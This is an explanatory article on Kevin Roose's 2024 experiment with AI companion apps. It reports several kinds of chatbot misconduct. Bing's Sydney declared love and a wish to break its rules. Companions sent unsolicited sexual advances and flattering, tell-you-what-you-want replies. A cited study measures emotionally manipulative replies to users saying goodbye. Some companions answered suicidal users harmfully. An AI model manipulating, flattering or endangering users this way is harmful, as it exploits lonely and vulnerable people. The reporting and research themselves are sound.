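# Kevin Roose's 2024 experiment in making friends with AI companion chatbots

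## Kevin Roose and AI companion apps in early 2024

In the spring of 2024 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent a month in daily conversation with eighteen AI companions he had created on six apps. AI companions are chatbot characters with a lasting name and personality that people use more for conversation and company than for tasks. Roose had heard that they would crowd out human friends and also that they could help the lonely, so he decided to try them himself. He described the month in a column, "Meet My A.I. Friends", published on 9 May 2024.

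### Roose and the Bing conversation

Roose has often made himself the subject of his reporting. As a student, he transferred from Brown University to spend a semester undercover at Liberty University, the preacher Jerry Falwell's evangelical college, and wrote his first book about it. His website also lists his attempts to escape his phone addiction and to manipulate chatbots into liking him. He had been a columnist at the Times since 2017, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026). In October 2022, he and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, launched the Times podcast Hard Fork, which they devoted almost entirely to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. Roose left the Times in August 2026 and now writes for The Atlantic. He and Newton also host Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast about AI, in partnership with the American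 public broadcaster NPR.

Roose was interested in chatbots as companions long before ChatGPT. As a teenager in the early 2000s, he spent hours talking to SmarterChild, a chatbot on AOL's instant messaging service that could look up the weather and was known for its snarky answers. Later he was fascinated by *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI. When ChatGPT appeared, Roose expected someone to use the technology to make realistic artificial friends fairly soon.

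Before he tried companion apps, Roose spent two hours on the evening of 14 February 2023 testing a chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how the exchange went wrong by stages. He began with ordinary questions about the program's name and rules. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It began to write that it wanted to be free of Microsoft's rules and to be alive. About an hour in, it gave its name as Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name, and wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you." Roose answered that he was happily married, and the chatbot contradicted him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, followed by more declarations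 of love.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why this had happened, though the length and range of the chat might have contributed. Roose admitted that he had deliberately pushed the program towards its limits. Microsoft soon capped conversations at five exchanges per session and fifty a day. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said it did this because very long sessions can confuse the underlying model.

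A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that other companies had also stripped the personality out of their chatbots, and he found the leading products dull. He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, but he regretted the size of the backlash his column had fed. It is hard to tell how much of the new caution resulted from his column, and Roose himself gave commercial reasons that would have applied without it.

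### What a companion app adds to a language model

Sydney, ChatGPT and the characters of 2024 all run on the same kind of program, a language model. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a chat, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation so far, one word or piece of a word at a time. When the user replies, it repeats the process with the longer text. This alone can explain a good deal of strange behaviour. Roose guessed that Sydney might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged answer likely.

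The same mechanism makes companions possible. If the model's input describes an old college friend with a dry sense of humour, the model will probably continue with a reply that such a friend might write. A companion app lets users create or choose characters of this kind. Each character has a name, a picture and a personality, and often a backstory, a short invented biography that includes how the user and character know each other. Several apps add long-term memory, which stores details from earlier chats and brings them into later ones. Many also offer voice calls and pictures, and some have group chats in which several companions reply to one another.

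Assistants such as ChatGPT were meant for questions and office work, and OpenAI gave every user much the same neutral helper. The large companies had designed their chatbots to remind people that they were talking to software, while companions rarely broke character. On *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends*, the Hard Fork podcast episode about the experiment, Roose told Newton that the apps looked a lot like ChatGPT and used very similar technology. He said that a name, a face and a backstory made the conversation feel different, but he could not say why.

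The technology was similar partly because many of the start-ups, Roose reported, took openly available models, such as Meta's, and adjusted them to be better at certain kinds of conversation or less filtered. They then built apps around these models and sold subscriptions. This spared small companies the enormous cost of training a model from scratch, but it also meant that the apps could vary widely in quality, depending on which model each one used.

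### Why the large laboratories stayed away

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models good enough for lifelike companions, but in Roose's account they held back because they thought it too risky to give a chatbot much personality or let users grow attached to it. Three months earlier, he had said that the big developers earned their money from corporate clients, who would not tolerate outbursts like Sydney's, and that they feared regulators, bad press and lawsuits.

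At a conference in October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to a future in which people are closer to AI friends than to human ones, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has 'deep misgivings' about people becoming friends with AI* (2023). He added that OpenAI had deliberately avoided giving ChatGPT a person's name. The company's rules partly reflected this view in January 2024, when its new store for customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, banned any that aimed at "fostering romantic companionship" (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). Despite the ban, users had filled the store within two days with bots under names like "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart", The Decoder reported.

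Anthropic addressed the problem in training. Its model Claude learned partly by criticising and revising its own answers against a written list of principles, which the company published in 2023 and, according to Fortune (2026), replaced in January 2026. Colwell's *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is Built?* reproduces a principle from the older list, an instruction to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". Anthropic had adapted it from rules that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote for a chatbot called Sparrow.

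Google's caution led two of its best-known researchers to leave. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had helped create LaMDA, a conversational model that Google guarded closely. They left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed, according to Fortune (2025), and founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. In *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, an October 2022 article in The Spokesman-Review, Shazeer explained the product by pointing to the millions of people who felt isolated or lonely, or needed someone to talk to.

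Some large technology companies were less reserved. Snapchat had added a chatbot called My AI in February 2023, and Meta had introduced assistants with backstories and the likenesses of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner. Roose had tried Meta's characters and thought them "both useless and excruciating", but he expected social media to be one of the places where ordinary people would first encounter AI friends.

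### The six apps and their market

Roose tested Nomi, Kindroid, Replika, Character.AI, Candy.ai and EVA. Replika was the oldest. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had built an AI version of a dead friend from his text messages, and her company, Luka, released the app in 2017. Nomi was only about a year old. Roose came to prefer Nomi and Kindroid because they had more advanced features and apparently better models. Character.AI let people chat with personalities that other users had made. EVA and Candy.ai focused on romance and allowed erotic role-play (ERP), which is sexual conversation with a companion in character. Nomi also allowed it, although its chief executive, Alex Cardinell, did not consider Nomi an erotic app.

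Most of the apps were free to download, but in May 2024 many charged between US$6 and US$16 a month for the better features, such as the ability to create several companions. Replika's paid version, which unlocked romantic and intimate conversation, cost US$69.99 a year in February 2024, or a little under US$6 a month (Hadero, 2024, *AI girlfriends and boyfriends are making their mark amid artificial intelligence boom*). Roose had read in the New York Post about a man who purportedly spent US$10,000 a month on AI girlfriends.

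The number of people using these products is less certain than the prices, because the companies supplied the figures and counted different things. Character.AI claimed 3.5 million daily users, a figure Newton quoted on Hard Fork in May 2024, adding that many of them were young. In February 2024, Kuyda said Replika had "millions" of active users but would not say how many paid. Nomi had hundreds of thousands of users in May 2024. Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors, counted eight companion apps among the fifty most used generative AI apps in March 2024. Several investors, who had some interest in saying so, told Roose that companionship was among the fastest-growing parts of the industry. Even a cautious reading of these numbers suggests that companion apps had millions of users, though most newspaper readers had probably never tried one.

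Those customers gave the apps a lot of private information. In February 2024 the non-profit Mozilla Foundation examined eleven romantic chatbot apps and found that almost all sold personal data, shared it for purposes such as targeted advertising, or explained too little about it in their privacy policies. Replika replied that its practices followed industry standards. Cardinell told Roose and Newton that Nomi had every reason to keep messages private because it showed no advertisements and made all its money from subscriptions.

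### Replika's change of 2023

Replika's users had already learned that the company behind a companion can change how it behaves. Some had complained that their companions flirted too much or made unwanted sexual advances, and in 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, changed the software to remove the erotic side. Other users valued that part of the relationship, and companions that had welcomed their advances suddenly began to reject them.

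Users protested that their companions had been "lobotomized", Business Insider reported, and some left for apps that still allowed erotic role-play. Luka then reversed the change. In June 2023 it also released Blush, a separate app for practising dating.

Roose also used the word "lobotomy" for what Microsoft did to Bing that year. The personality Microsoft removed had startled him in a two-hour conversation, while Replika's users lost a character they had talked to for months or years. The character's name and face stayed on the screen, but a product update had made it turn cold overnight. The start-up behind another app, Soulmate AI, shut it down in September 2023, and experts told Hadero they had seen distress among users in such cases.

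### Two opposed views

By the spring of 2024, Roose had talked to many people about AI companions. He told Cardinell that about half of them thought the idea was cool and could think of somebody it might help, while the rest were horrified.

The half who were horrified feared that time with chatbots would replace time with other people. Altman's misgivings were of this kind. Dorothy Leidner, a professor of business ethics at the University of Virginia, also worried that people whose companions always lean towards agreement do not learn to deal with conflict or to get along with people unlike themselves. On this view, a companion can do harm even if its user enjoys every minute, because the enjoyment keeps the user away from more difficult company.

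The case for AI companions started from loneliness. About one American adult in three reported feeling lonely at least once a week, and an AI companion is available at any hour and costs less than a therapist. Kuyda called a romantic relationship with an AI a potentially "very powerful mental wellness tool". Cardinell argued that people almost never replace a human with an AI, but turn to one when they have nobody to fill a gap. Both sold AI companions, and Cardinell also said that Nomi's active users spent several hours a day with it. Much of the disagreement is about what those hours replace, since a widower who would otherwise be alone with the television gives up less than a teenager who would otherwise be with classmates.

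There was little research to settle the question. Stanford researchers had surveyed roughly 1,000 students who had used Replika for more than a month, most of them lonely. A small share said that the app displaced their contact with people, and about three times as many said that it stimulated such contact. These results somewhat favour the optimists, but most of the students did not say how the app had affected their relationships, and the survey left out people who had quit within the first month.

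Roose talked to committed users and read their forums on Reddit and Discord, but he also wanted to see for himself what AI friendship was like. He went in expecting to find it hollow.

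## How Roose made eighteen AI friends and how well they conversed

Roose made his friends on six apps that all worked in much the same way. Each had a menu of companions that he could take as they were or customise from scratch, and he customised his. The apps asked what kind of companion he wanted, and Nomi's choices were a friend, a mentor or a romantic interest. He then chose personality traits and interests and, on most apps, designed an avatar, with settings for gender, body type and hair colour. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety, notes that users can build on a Nomi companion's key traits after creating it but cannot change them.

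Next, Roose wrote each friend a backstory of about a paragraph. Naomi was a social worker who lived in upstate New York with her husband and two children. She was "intelligent, sarcastic and spiritual without being too woo-woo", and she and Roose had been friends since college, with many fond memories of concerts and foreign travel. Peter was a world-class therapist as well as a friend. Turing, a Kindroid companion that Roose named after the mathematician Alan Turing, was a 38-year-old father of two in San Francisco who played music, cooked and was good at soccer. Later in 2024, in the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose thinks AI can help you talk it out*, Roose told the host, Rana el Kaliouby, that he could imagine someone like Turing in his real social life.

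Kindroid also had fields for shared memories and for sample messages showing how a companion should write. Purohit (2024), in *Inside the Pod*, reports that Roose used neither for Zoe, a lawyer and mother of two whom he consulted about parenting. As a result, hardly anything was recorded about their friendship, which supposedly went back to college.

Roose then texted his friends individually, sent them regular news of his life and asked for advice. On some apps he could also talk aloud and hear a synthetic voice answer. He also set up group chats. In "Fit Check" he posted photos of his outfits for comment, in "Tea Time" he shared gossip, and in "Roast Me" he invited insults. Some apps made him choose which companion would answer next, while others let the companions keep talking without him, and he sometimes came back to many unread messages.

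### From message to reply

Suppose Roose texts Naomi that he is dreading a deadline. The language model does not retain their earlier chats, so the app has to include whatever the model needs from them in the input. *Long Term Memory*, a technical description by Convai, describes one way to do this. Convai makes AI characters but did not make any of the apps Roose used. Its software keeps a fixed number of recent messages. When the conversation exceeds that number, the software summarises part of it into a memory that records topics, personal details and emotions, and merges memories that are very similar. It then combines the backstory, the stored memories and the recent messages into a single prompt, which the model continues with a reply. Naomi's prompt might contain the paragraph about the social worker, a note that Roose gets nervous about work, the last few messages and the new one.

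Other companion systems work in a similar way. *A Life of Its Own*, a 2026 study of the code and instructions developers use to configure them, describes software that feeds selected memories into later prompts. The documentation for Roose's two favourite apps is consistent with this but less detailed. Kindroid's description from early 2024, which AppleVis' *Kindroid* reproduces, mentions a backstory and "key memories". Nomi advertises short-term and long-term memory. Neither explains how the app decides which memories to use.

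According to Swell AI's *Transcript for Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends*, Roose said on Hard Fork that, as he understood it, the app handles voice conversations by transcribing the user's speech, giving the text to the model and having a synthetic voice read out the answer. Kindroid advertises both audio transcription and text-to-speech. A plain transcript loses the tone of voice and, unless the software labels the speakers, who is talking. The spoken replies could lose expression too. One Kindroid user wrote on AppleVis that the narration would say "He laughs", and that she would love to hear an actual laugh. Converting between speech and text also took time. Roose waited five or ten seconds for an answer, which he compared to calling a friend on a satellite phone in the jungle, and an AppleVis reviewer reported about twenty seconds.

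At least one of the apps had a setting called "back-channelling", which let companions draw on each other's private chats with the user. If Roose told Peter about a problem at work, Jared, his fitness adviser, might bring it up later in a group chat. Roose thought the feature should be called "Snitch Mode". OpenAI made the opposite choice when it introduced group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the program does not use a person's private memory in a group or form new memories from the group's discussion. A ChatGPT group can include other people, so sharing private memories could reveal something embarrassing to them. Roose was the only human in his groups, so back-channelling mostly made it seem as if his friends talked about him.

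### Encouragement, advice and Peter's assessment

Roose first understood why people liked these apps when he was backstage before a talk. The audience was larger than he had expected, and he was nervous, so he texted some of his AI friends. One told him that he had done this before and that everyone in the audience wanted him to succeed. He thought the advice fairly generic, but it made him feel better, and the talk went fine. It helped that the companion answered at once, when his human friends might have been busy.

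The everyday advice was similarly useful. Zoe helped Roose with his toddler's tantrums, and he asked for a summary of a book on the subject that he owned but had not read. The friends in Fit Check generally liked his clothes but occasionally objected, for example to a shirt that did not go with his trousers.

Peter's assessment impressed Roose more. About two weeks into the month, he mentioned some anxiety about a work project and asked Peter to assess him based on everything it had learned. Peter praised his intelligence and courage in dealing with anxiety, then described "a tension between your desire to be vulnerable and authentic" and a need to impress others. Roose wrote that human therapists had given him less accurate feedback for a lot more money.

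Peter's description would fit many people, though. Most people who are anxious about their work want to impress somebody, and few would deny that they want to be authentic. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, telling each of them it was their own, and they rated it as highly accurate. Among other things, it said that they needed other people's admiration and had learned not to reveal too much of themselves, which is similar to what Peter wrote. Psychologists call this readiness to accept general descriptions as personal the Barnum effect.

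Peter did not need much memory to write the assessment either. Roose had already mentioned anxiety and work in his question, and he had asked for a therapist in the backstory. The assessment may have been true of Roose, who can judge that better than his readers can. But he could have felt the same recognition if Peter had forgotten everything he had told it before that day. A better test would have been to mix Peter's paragraph with ones it had written about other users and see if Roose could pick out his own. Months later, Turing told el Kaliouby that Roose should take more risks. Roose guessed that he agreed, though he was "not exactly sure what he's talking about".

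Purohit thought the companions' replies were comparable to those of ordinary ChatGPT or Claude, but Roose found talking to them more emotional, which he attributed to each friend's consistent face and personality. According to Every's *Kevin Roose Has 18 New Best Friends*, he also cited ChatGPT's repeated reminders that it was only a language model. His explanation is plausible, but he never compared the same model with and without a name and a backstory.

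### Chess, mushrooms and mild insults

Claire, one of his companions on EVA, was much less convincing. Claire complained of boredom and suggested chess, and Roose invited it to move first. Claire replied with a stage direction between asterisks, "plays chess". When he asked what the move was, Claire answered, "Checkmate!" Characters in role-play often narrate their actions, and the model had narrated a chess game without naming a move. The app presumably had no chess program, so the model would have had to keep track of the board in text. Roose could hardly believe that people paid for the worst of the apps.

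Roose had designed Alyssa to talk like someone who goes to Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. When he asked for help with a speech, Alyssa suggested telling the audience about the time they had all taken hallucinogenic mushrooms and he had seen the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines outstrip human intelligence, in a slice of pizza. None of this had happened. All kinds of language models produce such false statements, known as hallucinations, but Roose's set-up encouraged them. Naomi's backstory, for example, gave the two of them years of fond memories but didn't name a single concert or trip. If he had asked about one, the model would have had to invent it or break character.

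Roose minded these errors less from AI friends than he would have at work. Newton disliked them more than Roose did, and thought he might feel lonelier if a companion reminisced with him about an adventure they had never had.

For a similar reason, the companions invited Roose to meet for coffee or go on a hike. Each backstory described a person with a body and a home, and the model continued the conversation as such a person might. A reminder that the companion was software would have prevented the mistake but also brought back the interruptions that Roose disliked in ChatGPT.

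In Roast Me, the friends were too nice. Anna, a no-nonsense trial lawyer, did call Roose clueless about social media trends and his TikTok videos embarrassing. He admitted that this was fair, but his human friends were much better at roasting him. He suspected that the developers had trained the companions always to be positive. He told el Kaliouby that they tended to tell users what they want to hear, and that he had to write instructions against it. These instructions had a limited effect because a few lines of character description do not undo a model's training.

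### Newton meets Turing

On Hard Fork, Roose introduced Newton to Turing, and they talked for about twelve minutes, with the pauses cut out. Turing, whose backstory includes children and soccer, first described its weekend, saying it had been to a family barbecue and taught the kids some soccer tricks. Newton replied that he had built an orphanage with his bare hands and was about to convert it into condos. Turing told him it was still proud of him and advised him to be honest and transparent with his critics.

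Turing kept calling Newton "Kev". When Newton said he was Casey, it laughed and used the right name, but it soon went back to "Kev". Roose explained again that Newton was speaking, and Turing apologised, but it still called Newton "Kev" when he asked for a margarita recipe. The most likely cause is that Newton's words were transcribed and reached the model as text from Roose's account, and Roose was the only person the backstory had prepared it to talk to.

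The missing tone of voice also partly explains Turing's trouble with jokes, but the orphanage story is obviously a joke even on paper. A better model, or one trained less to be supportive, might have noticed. Turing did pick up on a possible joke when Newton asked for tips on financial crimes, saying it hoped he was kidding and recommending freelance work. Cardinell told the hosts that Nomi, too, had a lot to learn about subtext, such as whether a short reply means that something is bothering the user.

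Memory was also a problem. Turing and Roose had been discussing the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Roose told Turing early on that this could be their private thing, but it brought up the book or Stoicism at least three more times. The earlier discussion was probably still in the prompt, and the model did not give enough weight to Roose's request to leave it out.

Newton then asked for an example of Roose helping someone, and Turing made up a fundraiser for a neighbour's medical expenses. Newton replied with his own invention, that Roose had spent the money on a trip to Hawaii. Turing answered, "I guess everyone has their moments, right?" and added that friendship is not about judging every action. A few minutes earlier, it had assured Newton that it would tell him if it thought he had bad intentions.

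Turing had no way to check either story, and it accepted Newton's as readily as its own backstory. It then defended Roose, as the loyal friend in that backstory might. Newton was trying to make Turing look foolish, so the conversation is a harsh test of how it handles ordinary chat. Still, a user might well sincerely confess to something shameful, and Turing excused the theft of money meant for a sick neighbour without asking any questions about it.

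### Which limits remain

The leading models of 2024 could make a first move in chess, so Claire's failure to do so was the fault of a weak product. Voice chat has improved a great deal since then. In late May 2024, Kindroid announced faster calls and a setting, on by default, that stopped companions from narrating their actions aloud. Later that year, Roose tried a new ChatGPT voice mode that picked up sarcasm and tone more easily because it processed sound directly instead of using a transcript. Kindroid now advertises voices that laugh, whisper and sigh, and users can interrupt them.

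Memory has improved too. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that Replika companions often forgot users' hobbies and sometimes even their names, although the app kept summaries of their chats. In May 2024 Cardinell called Nomi's memory "incredible" but admitted that it had gaps. In December 2025, *Hindsight is 20/20* described a system that organises what a model has been told and retrieves it when needed. A fairly small open model's accuracy on long-conversation tests was 39% when it was given the whole history and 83.6% when it used this system. A larger model using the system reached 91.4% on one of the tests.

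Users of companion apps still find memory errors. One reviewer of Kindroid complained that when his character's wife and her best friend had babies at the same time, the wife suddenly thought she had twins. Even accurate recall can be unwelcome. The users in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) liked it when a companion picked up a shared activity, for instance by asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet. But one of them had tried to move on from a painful experience that the companion kept bringing up. Turing's repeated references to Marcus Aurelius were a harmless case of the same fault.

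Better models may still invent camping trips, and more believable ones, because Roose asked them in their backstories to play old friends.

### One user, one month

Roose was an unusual user, with close friends and a good marriage. He told Newton that his biggest social problem was finding time for the people he already knew. He could laugh at Alyssa's mushroom story or delete an annoying companion without losing anyone he depended on. Someone lonelier might have got more out of Peter, or been more hurt by its mistakes.

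A month was also a short time to get to know eighteen companions, and Roose found it exhausting to keep up with them all. Some of the appeal may have been novelty, and any slower effects, good or bad, would not have had time to appear. He did not measure his mood or loneliness before and after. He also did not take the same worries to an ordinary chatbot, a human friend or a diary for comparison, so simply putting his nerves into words backstage may have been what calmed him.

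Roose was also writing a column, and a reporter with a deadline is likely to ask for assessments and insults he can quote, and to print the most striking replies. The column included Peter's assessment and Claire's chess game, but Roose did not say how many ordinary exchanges he left out.

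## Romance, sales pressure and users in distress

With his wife's permission, Roose also created several AI girlfriends and tried sexual conversation with them, but it didn't appeal to him. Some of the apps reminded him of a phone sex line. Others seemed exploitative, because they attracted lonely users with the promise of romance and then tried to sell them AI-generated nude "selfies" of their companions. One girlfriend, Cassidy, sent him pictures of anatomically improbable sex acts. He deleted Claire, his EVA companion, after it sent him many messages like "Hey, I'm a little lonely, wanna talk for a bit?"

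Some apps let users decide whether companions may write to them first, and Roose told Newton that a few of them abused the setting. Before he could delete a companion, many of the companies made him type its name and warned him that it would be gone forever, which he called "a little guilt trip".

Companions meant to be platonic also turned romantic or sexual. Roose had told Ayla, on Replika, to act like "just a friend", but it sent him an unsolicited love poem. In Tea Time, his gossip group, he returned from a break to find two companions in a long sexual role-play with each other. He thought it came out of nowhere, but he also told Newton that he liked to stir up the group, for instance by asking whether anyone had unshared feelings about the others. A model could easily continue that question as a love scene, so Roose may have started the role-play himself, though this kind of explanation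 fits Ayla's poem less well.

### Why companions drift towards romance

The first of Roose's two explanations was that language models learn from romance novels and love stories and may imitate them. Newton added that a good part of the internet's text is erotic fan fiction. Sydney's behaviour supports Roose's explanation, since Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain from a search engine that declared its love. But ordinary assistants learn from similar text and rarely send love poems, because their developers train them to behave differently. The training text may therefore explain where the romance comes from, but not why companion apps leave so much of it in.

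Roose's more cynical explanation was that companies steer users towards romance because attached users stay longer and spend more. The companies did have a motive, since Replika charged for romantic conversation, other apps sold pictures, and Cardinell estimated that more than half of Nomi's users had at least one romantic companion. This shows that romance sells, but not that anyone at Replika wanted Ayla to write to a user who had asked for a friend. Unwanted advances also annoyed customers, who were complaining about them before Replika's 2023 change. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines Replika reviews that report uninvited sexual messages. About 40% of these reviews (317) gave too little detail to show what had led to the behaviour. Because the study covers only complaints, it cannot show how common the problem was.

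Cardinell gave a third explanation on Hard Fork. He first blamed Roose's "animal magnetism", then said that every decision in training a model has indirect effects. A developer who wants users to feel loved may train a companion not to reject their advances. Taken far enough, that training could produce a companion that makes its own advances. He saw this as a side effect of traits that were good to encourage.

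Some later evidence fits his account. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, classified the main emotion in 1,674 Replika replies. Curiosity accounted for 39.8% and caring for 20.7%, while disapproval was rare. But they had set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, so their results cannot show whether a platonic companion drifts into romance. Cardinell cited no controlled test of his idea. A developer could run one by training two versions of a model, only one of them to welcome romantic advances, and counting the love poems each sent to users who wanted a friend.

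The explanations are compatible. Chatbots probably learn romantic behavior from love stories, and training them to be agreeable weakens an instruction to remain friends. Companies that profit from romance then have less reason to correct this behavior.

### How apps answer a goodbye

Claire sent her pleas while Roose was away. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companions write when a user tries to leave. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.) They first looked at real conversations with three chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of these conversations, and more often in longer ones.

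The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as making users feel they were leaving too soon, implying that the companion would suffer, or describing the companion as physically holding them back.

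| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, served as a contrast. Its result shows that a companion can let users leave, but the differences among the other five do not neatly match their business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The researchers left open whether the replies came from deliberate instructions, from optimising the models or from an unintended effect of training. They did not test Nomi, Kindroid, EVA or Candy.ai.

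To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral answer or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral answer, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. The most effective manipulative answer was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The researchers described the largest increase in messages as up to fourteenfold, though it amounted to only three or four extra messages.

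Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the more forceful replies often made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated the company behind it. Clingy and coercive replies made them more likely to want to quit the app and warn others, but the "one more thing" reply did not. Customers may therefore quit and criticize an app that behaves like Claire, while a subtler app may keep them longer without hurting its reputation.

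### The argument over self-harm

Nomi allowed erotic role-play because, Cardinell said, it was not the company's place to tell people how to interact with a companion they felt close to. He mentioned a user who had never told anyone about being abused as a child before telling a Nomi. He thought a filter that cut off such a conversation would make the user feel that a corporation had interrupted. The company tried to give its companions a moral code and relied on them to judge each situation, rather than banning a long list of subjects.

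Newton asked what happened when a user mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell again said he would leave the response to the companion, which might remember earlier conversations and whether the user was under stress at work. He said it could suggest a helpline if that seemed right, but should do so in character because users did not want a scripted response. Newton found it "kind of absurd" to put staying in character first, and wanted the company to provide help itself. Cardinell answered that sometimes the right response from a friend was a hug, as he knew from a past relationship. Newton replied that Cardinell, as a human being, could notice if someone was making a plan and do more.

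Cardinell then conceded that there was a good argument for having the app show help resources separately from the companion's reply, so that the companion could still answer in character. This would have met much of Newton's objection, though Cardinell did not promise to do it.

The disagreement depends on how well a companion judges danger. Some Replika users have credited the app with talking them out of suicide. But *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) includes an exchange in which a user told Replika of a plan to die the next day and it answered, "Whatever you choose, do it mindfully". Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika more systematically with nine simulated users, who had conditions such as depression and eating disorders or identified as incels. They classed 15.2% of its replies as harmful, often because Replika had mirrored or normalised something dangerous. They chose the scenarios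 to bring out such failures, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. Still, Cardinell's trust matters most for people in these situations.

### Sewell Setzer and the failures on Nomi

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, before Roose began his experiment. The case became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, and Roose wrote about it in "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" Setzer had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts.

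In one exchange that Roose published, the chatbot told Setzer not to talk that way and said it would die if it lost him. It stayed in character, as Cardinell would have wanted, and discouraged him, but it also used its own supposed need as a reason for him to stay. Character.AI had not yet introduced its helpline message.

Garcia alleged that the company had offered teenagers a dangerous and addictive product without proper safeguards. The messages are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot establish how much it contributed to Setzer's death, and no court decided that question. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits in 2026 that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, and Garcia's was among them.

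In early 2025, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that a Nomi companion had encouraged a user, Al Nowatzki, to kill himself and had told him how. Nowatzki, who experiments with chatbots, was in no danger and had deliberately steered the conversation to suicide. When he reported it, a company representative answered that Nomi did not want to censor the companion's "language and thoughts", which was close to what Cardinell had said on the podcast. The transcripts show that the companion's judgement could fail completely, though not how often this happens to people who are really in distress.

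### Age limits and companion laws

When Newton worried about young people growing up with AI companions, Cardinell replied that Nomi was strictly for adults but did not explain how it checked users' ages. Character.AI had allowed teenagers from the start. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, and that in 2026 it announced further measures to direct users who mentioned self-harm to support.

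By then two states had written part of Newton's position into law. New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human.

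California's law followed in January 2026. An operator must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must publish its protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Neither law forbids a companion from answering in character. An app could meet the referral requirement with Cardinell's compromise of showing a separate notice beside the reply. The laws do much less about the techniques in the goodbye study, since a companion can remind a user that it is an AI and still send messages begging the user to stay.

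### The large laboratories since 2024

The restraint Roose had admired at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic soon weakened at OpenAI. Four days after his column appeared, the company demonstrated a ChatGPT voice that laughed and flirted, and Altman posted the word "her", an apparent reference to the film. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December, but the company later postponed it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Raine had started out using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so OpenAI faced the dangers Newton raised even though it had stayed out of the companion business.

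Google rehired Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas in August 2024 and licensed Character.AI's technology, but did not take over the app. Anthropic changed least, and its 2025 usage policy still prohibited erotic chats. Other large developers allowed much more. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI gave its chatbot Grok a flirtatious anime companion called Ani. A month later, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed the passage.

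### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' chats

Roose had also asked Cardinell how Nomi protected what people told it. Cardinell said that the app had to store sensitive details for its memory to work, but collected little identifying information. Users could give a false name, and those who signed up through Apple could hide their email address. He did not directly answer Roose's concerns about hackers or the use of messages to train models. They also did not discuss what would happen to the messages if a companion company failed.

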